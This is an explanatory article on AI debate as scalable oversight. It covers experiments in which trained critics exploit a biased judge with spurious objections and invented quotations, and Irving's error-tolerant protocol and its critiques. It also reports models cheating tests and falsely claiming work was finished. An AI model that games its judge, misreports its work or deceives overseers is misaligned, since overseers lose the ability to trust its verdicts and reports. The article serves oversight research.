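In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long text. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think that players trained by debate will usually learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them in some way.

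Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026). The model's solutions became more accurate, but its critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the judge's verdicts got worse. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the mathematics problems were too easy. The model could already solve most of them, so Wells and colleagues weakened it by restricting its reasoning. In both experiments, solutions improved even though critics learned to argue unfairly. That may be acceptable to a developer who wants only the solutions, but it would be a problem if she also needs to trust the verdicts.

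When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length, cheating became more rewarding. The critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the other side had misread the problem. Letting the first model reply made the judge more reliable and the solutions more accurate, even though the replies were full of capital letters and accusations. With the stronger judge, replies did not help. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), which tested debate without training the debaters, also found no benefit from replies.

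Some simpler remedies failed, including having the judge compare two solutions, as raters do in RLHF. The model learned to exploit this judge even faster than one that saw a single solution at a time, because the judge's preference depended on things other than correctness. But training with debate soon overrode a model's instructions to give wrong answers, probably because solving the problem was an easier way to win. Kenton and colleagues consider this a mild test, since a model that had learned during training to mislead might be harder to change.

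Mathematics also suits debate because a judge can check a disputed step. Kenton and colleagues expect AI judges to have more trouble telling sound arguments from merely plausible ones on questions of value or taste. Even in mathematics, the judge limited how well the critic learned. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately when the researchers trained it on the correct answers, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge was hard to persuade or its votes were too noisy to learn from.

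## A debate protocol meant to survive some systematic error

A judge's bias can outweigh the advantage of truth in a debate, so debaters who want to win have a reason to exploit it. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that the verdicts of 369 judges shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used rhetoric aimed at a cognitive bias. Irving, who helped propose debate in 2018, suggested changing the rules so that a debate can still reach the right result when the judge makes some consistent mistakes. His post, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), sketches a protocol but reports no experiments.

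### A judge who is sometimes wrong

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a million-line program is safe to run. Nobody can judge that directly, but an argument that it is safe can be broken into smaller and smaller claims until a person can check each one, such as whether a particular line deletes a file. Asking people to check every claim would take far too long. In a debate, the two AIs pick one claim they disagree about, then one part of that claim, and so on, so the judge checks only the few small claims left at the end. In theory, if both sides play well, the verdict is the same as if people had checked every claim.

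Irving treats the person as an oracle, which in computer science means a box that answers questions without showing how. Asking often enough cancels out random errors in the answers, but consistent mistakes remain. If people always wrongly believe that a certain command is harmless, even the full set of their answers leads to the wrong verdict, and a perfect debate will reach the same one.

No protocol could cope with a person who was wrong about everything, so Irving assumes a limit:

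probability that the person is wrong about a question drawn from μ ≤ ε

Here μ is a probability distribution over questions. If ε is 1%, the person is consistently wrong on at most 1% of questions, weighted by how often they come up, and nobody has to know which questions those are.

One AI, Alice, argues that a claim is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Under the new rule, Bob also chooses a set of questions that make up at most a share ε of the total, and whenever the debate reaches one of them, he can replace the person's answer with any answer he likes. If both AIs have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives every such choice.

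Letting Bob overwrite some of the judge's answers allows him to undo the judge's mistakes. Suppose a false claim looks true only because the judge is wrong about certain questions. By assumption, those questions make up at most ε of the total, so Bob can choose exactly that set and put in the right answers, which makes Alice lose.

The drawback is that Bob can also overwrite correct answers. The person may already be wrong on a share ε of questions, and Bob can make another ε wrong, so Alice can be sure of winning with a true claim only if her argument still holds when a share 2ε of the answers are wrong. A win is therefore good evidence for her claim, but she may also lose with a true claim because her argument had too little support.

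### One answer against several

Suppose ε is 1% and Alice claims that a program never reveals a user's password. If her argument rests on one human answer, and that question makes up 0.4% of the total, Bob can include the question in his set, reverse the answer and win, even if the answer was correct.

Now suppose Alice has five separate questions, each worth 0.4%, and the majority of the answers decides the claim. Bob can overwrite two of them (0.8%) but not three (1.2%). If the person answered all five correctly, three correct answers remain and Alice wins. If the person was wrong about one, Bob can overwrite two more and win. With nine questions, Alice always wins, because the person can be wrong about at most two and Bob can overwrite at most two others, which leaves at least five correct answers.

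The errors don't have to be statistically independent. One misconception can make several answers wrong, and Alice still wins as long as the person's errors together stay within ε. A misconception that made all nine answers wrong would affect 3.6% of questions and so violate the assumption.

The example favors Alice, because each real question about one program would be a tiny share of everything people might have to judge. If there are a million equally common questions, Bob can overwrite 10,000 of them, including all nine of hers. Extra support helps only when it comes from more questions than Bob can overwrite.

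Some problems have this property. Suppose a person multiplies by 37 correctly except for an unknown 1% of numbers, and Alice needs 37 × 512. The protocol can pick a random number r from a very large range, ask for 37 × (512 + r) and 37 × r, and subtract. Each question has about a 1% chance of using a number the person gets wrong, so the result is right at least 98% of the time, and the majority of five attempts is wrong less than 0.01% of the time. Bob has to choose his set before anyone picks r, so he can't target these questions. It is much less clear how to recover a judgement of whether an AI is honest from answers to other, random questions.

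### A frozen copy of Bob

Bob's set has to specify, for every possible question, whether he would overwrite the answer. Nobody could write all of that down, so Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob once he has seen the main question. The copy, called Cliff, decides whether Bob may overwrite the answer to any smaller question. Cliff returns to the same frozen state after each reply, so he can't adapt his choices as the debate goes on. Cliff is also tested on questions drawn from μ to check that he stays within the limit. If ε is 1%, he should allow overwriting on about 10 in 1,000 questions at most, and 30 would be strong evidence that he was over the limit.

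This version requires Cliff to work out a great deal before the debate starts, since he must already know which answers matter. Irving considered building Cliff up gradually during the debate but did not see how, because different branches of an argument can lead to overlapping questions. Real debaters also have limited computing power, so they could guard only against sets of errors that they can describe efficiently. Irving expects a useful guarantee to survive this limit, but he is not confident.

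### Rare errors that become common

The protocol also depends on which questions count towards ε. Irving distinguishes a natural distribution of questions, such as those people normally receive, from the distribution that trained debaters produce, which can be very different.

Suppose people are wrong about 1% of ordinary questions, and half of these errors are on oddly constructed questions that make up 1% of all the questions. People are wrong about half of the odd questions. If debaters learn to ask only odd questions, the judge's error rate rises from 1% to 50%, although her ability has not changed.

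If Bob's limit is 1% of the questions in the debate, he can correct only a small part of these errors, and false claims can win. If it is 1% of ordinary questions, he can overwrite every odd question. A perfect Bob would then block the false claims, but true claims that depend on odd questions could not win either. Irving concludes that a low error rate on ordinary questions is not enough to make a debate safe. A developer can observe what trained debaters ask, but she may not know the distribution of ordinary questions. In both cases, she still has to assume the limit on errors.

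Training could easily push debaters in this direction, because a dishonest debater gains by moving the argument to wherever the judge is weakest. Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at AISI, made this point in a February 2026 talk. His *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026) proposed juries of human judges as a partial remedy. Like any majority vote, however, a jury can amplify a bias that most of its members share. Liu and colleagues cite a later paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata on the benefits and weaknesses of juries.

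### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, asked in a comment on Irving's post how anyone could measure ε. Many of the questions that matter have no known answers to compare people's answers with.

One of Irving's two replies was that more resources sometimes produce more accurate answers, so developers could compare ordinary judges with teams of experts who have more time. This approach also requires knowing μ, which he said is hard. As with the fact-checkers' labels in Google DeepMind's study, the comparison would not reveal any error that both groups share.

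Irving's other reply was that developers could raise ε until the AI stopped making progress on a task such as safety research, then lower it a little. He said this option "isn't amazing", though he expects developers to set many safety parameters this way. It gives as much protection as useful work allows, but people's actual error rate could still be higher than ε.

Dai's other objection was an analogy with the halting problem, the question of whether a given computer program will ever stop, which no general method can answer for every program. Dai imagined a debate about whether one program stops, with the person replaced by an oracle that can answer the question for any program. Only a tiny fraction of all programs behave in ways that bear on the one being debated, so Bob can overwrite all of the oracle's relevant answers, and Alice loses unless she can prove the result herself. Dai wasn't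 sure how relevant the analogy was. He also asked whether Bob chooses his set after seeing the main question, as happens in the version with Cliff.

Irving's reply did not address the analogy. The analogy doesn't show that false claims would win, since Bob's power only makes it harder for Alice to prove anything. But a protocol that rejects nearly every true claim is useless, and developers would be tempted to lower ε. The most important open question about the proposal is probably whether safety questions resemble the halting problem or the multiplication example.

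Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thought the error model was too simple because people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated, and manipulation pushes their errors in a predictable direction. The limit ε covers errors of any pattern, so this doesn't invalidate the protocol, but it suggests that ε could change during a debate, since a debater might manipulate the judge into making more mistakes.

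Dai and Irving also discussed what happens when AI leads people to questions unlike any they have considered before. Dai worried that people accept wrong philosophical ideas easily and are hard to talk out of them. Irving answered with the example of Newtonian physics, which is wrong at extreme speeds and scales but reliable within limits that physicists have tested. An AI might be unable to convince people of a better theory but still able to show them that a question lies outside the limits of their current one. The protocol could then report uncertainty instead of a verdict. Irving accepted that this would restrict what people could use the AI for, and that the restriction might be fatal if they were competing against AIs without it.

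### Safety research that people cannot check

AI companies increasingly use AI for research, including research on whether the next model is safe. The AISI paper *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl, Irving and colleagues, 2026) argues that this could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if no AI is trying to sabotage the work.

They are concerned with what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a much more capable one. Recognising a bus in a photograph is also a fuzzy task, but it is easy to supervise. Scientists have often made the harder kind of judgement badly. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, and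 abandoned the idea only after further experiments and a new theory. Scientists in most fields can correct their mistakes in this way, but a developer who wrongly concludes that an AI is safe may release it before anyone finds the error.

Bowkis and colleagues expect research errors made by AI to be harder to catch than those made by humans. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the rest. AI systems also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to check for, such as naming a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Current models already misreport their work on some tasks. On impossible coding problems, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and 29% of GPT-5.5's samples included a false claim that the work was finished.

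Correct research can also mislead when someone combines it badly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new model is not scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own. If each paper has a 20% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, all ten are wrong about once in ten million cases. But if every paper relies on the same theory of how models behave, and half of each paper's risk comes from that theory, all ten are wrong at least 10% of the time.

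Checking the papers one at a time would not reveal this. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, an informal note by an independent student, makes the same point about a related protocol, prover–estimator debate, whose guarantee relies on independent evidence. If a hidden flaw makes all the evidence wrong at once 5% of the time, each piece has a 5% error rate, just as it might if the errors were independent, but a majority vote over a thousand pieces is still wrong 5% of the time.

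Irving's rule offers some protection here, but only if the debate turns the shared theory into a question for the judge. Bob can then overwrite that one answer, and Alice's ten papers no longer help her. The rule doesn't require anyone to raise a theory that stays hidden as a background assumption. Bowkis and colleagues identify a deeper mismatch between debate, which breaks a claim into steps of a deductive argument, and a safety assessment, which combines many probabilities that depend on one another in complicated ways. Some of the smaller questions are also vague, such as how relevant a given experiment is. Breaking up the problem still helps if people judge the parts better than the whole, but nobody knows how often they do.

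One suggestion is to reduce the amount of evidence. AI agents would write a few new papers that capture the findings of a large body of research, and developers would score these papers by how well another agent could use them to predict the original conclusions. People could then check the short version, which would have fewer hidden connections for them to miss.

### What AISI wants to measure

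Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, write that researchers have barely examined the psychology of the judgements that AI training depends on. They name biased and context-sensitive judgement as one of five bottlenecks, along with contested values, limited attention, weak reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and lack of expertise. AISI's cognitive science agenda turns some of these into experiments. It asks researchers to find out

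- whether training improves when confident ratings count for more, or when raters whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy count for less
- whether pooling several raters' answers, or letting raters talk before they decide, makes the results more accurate
- how long raters should spend on each choice, given that more time means fewer ratings
- which questions to an AI best help people to discover whether its answer is right
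- how far people ignore or over-rely on AI assistants, compared with the best use of an assistant of that accuracy
- how much the outcome of a procedure such as debate changes when someone makes a small change to its inputs.

The last of these is the most directly relevant to Irving's protocol. If a slight rewording reverses a judge's answer, as it did for some raters in Ghafouri and colleagues' data, a debater can search for wording that produces a favorable answer. The agenda also calls for testing how well people stay alert for rare failures when nearly everything they review is harmless.

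None of these items requires measuring ε itself, or how much more often people err on the questions that trained debaters produce. Researchers could measure both on tasks that experts can judge reliably and other people can't, a setting that Bowkis and colleagues suggest. They could train debaters on such a task, then give non-experts the small questions that reach the judge, along with ordinary questions from the same field. Comparing the non-experts' answers with the experts' would give an error rate for each kind of question. Developers would have to extrapolate to questions that experts can't judge reliably either.
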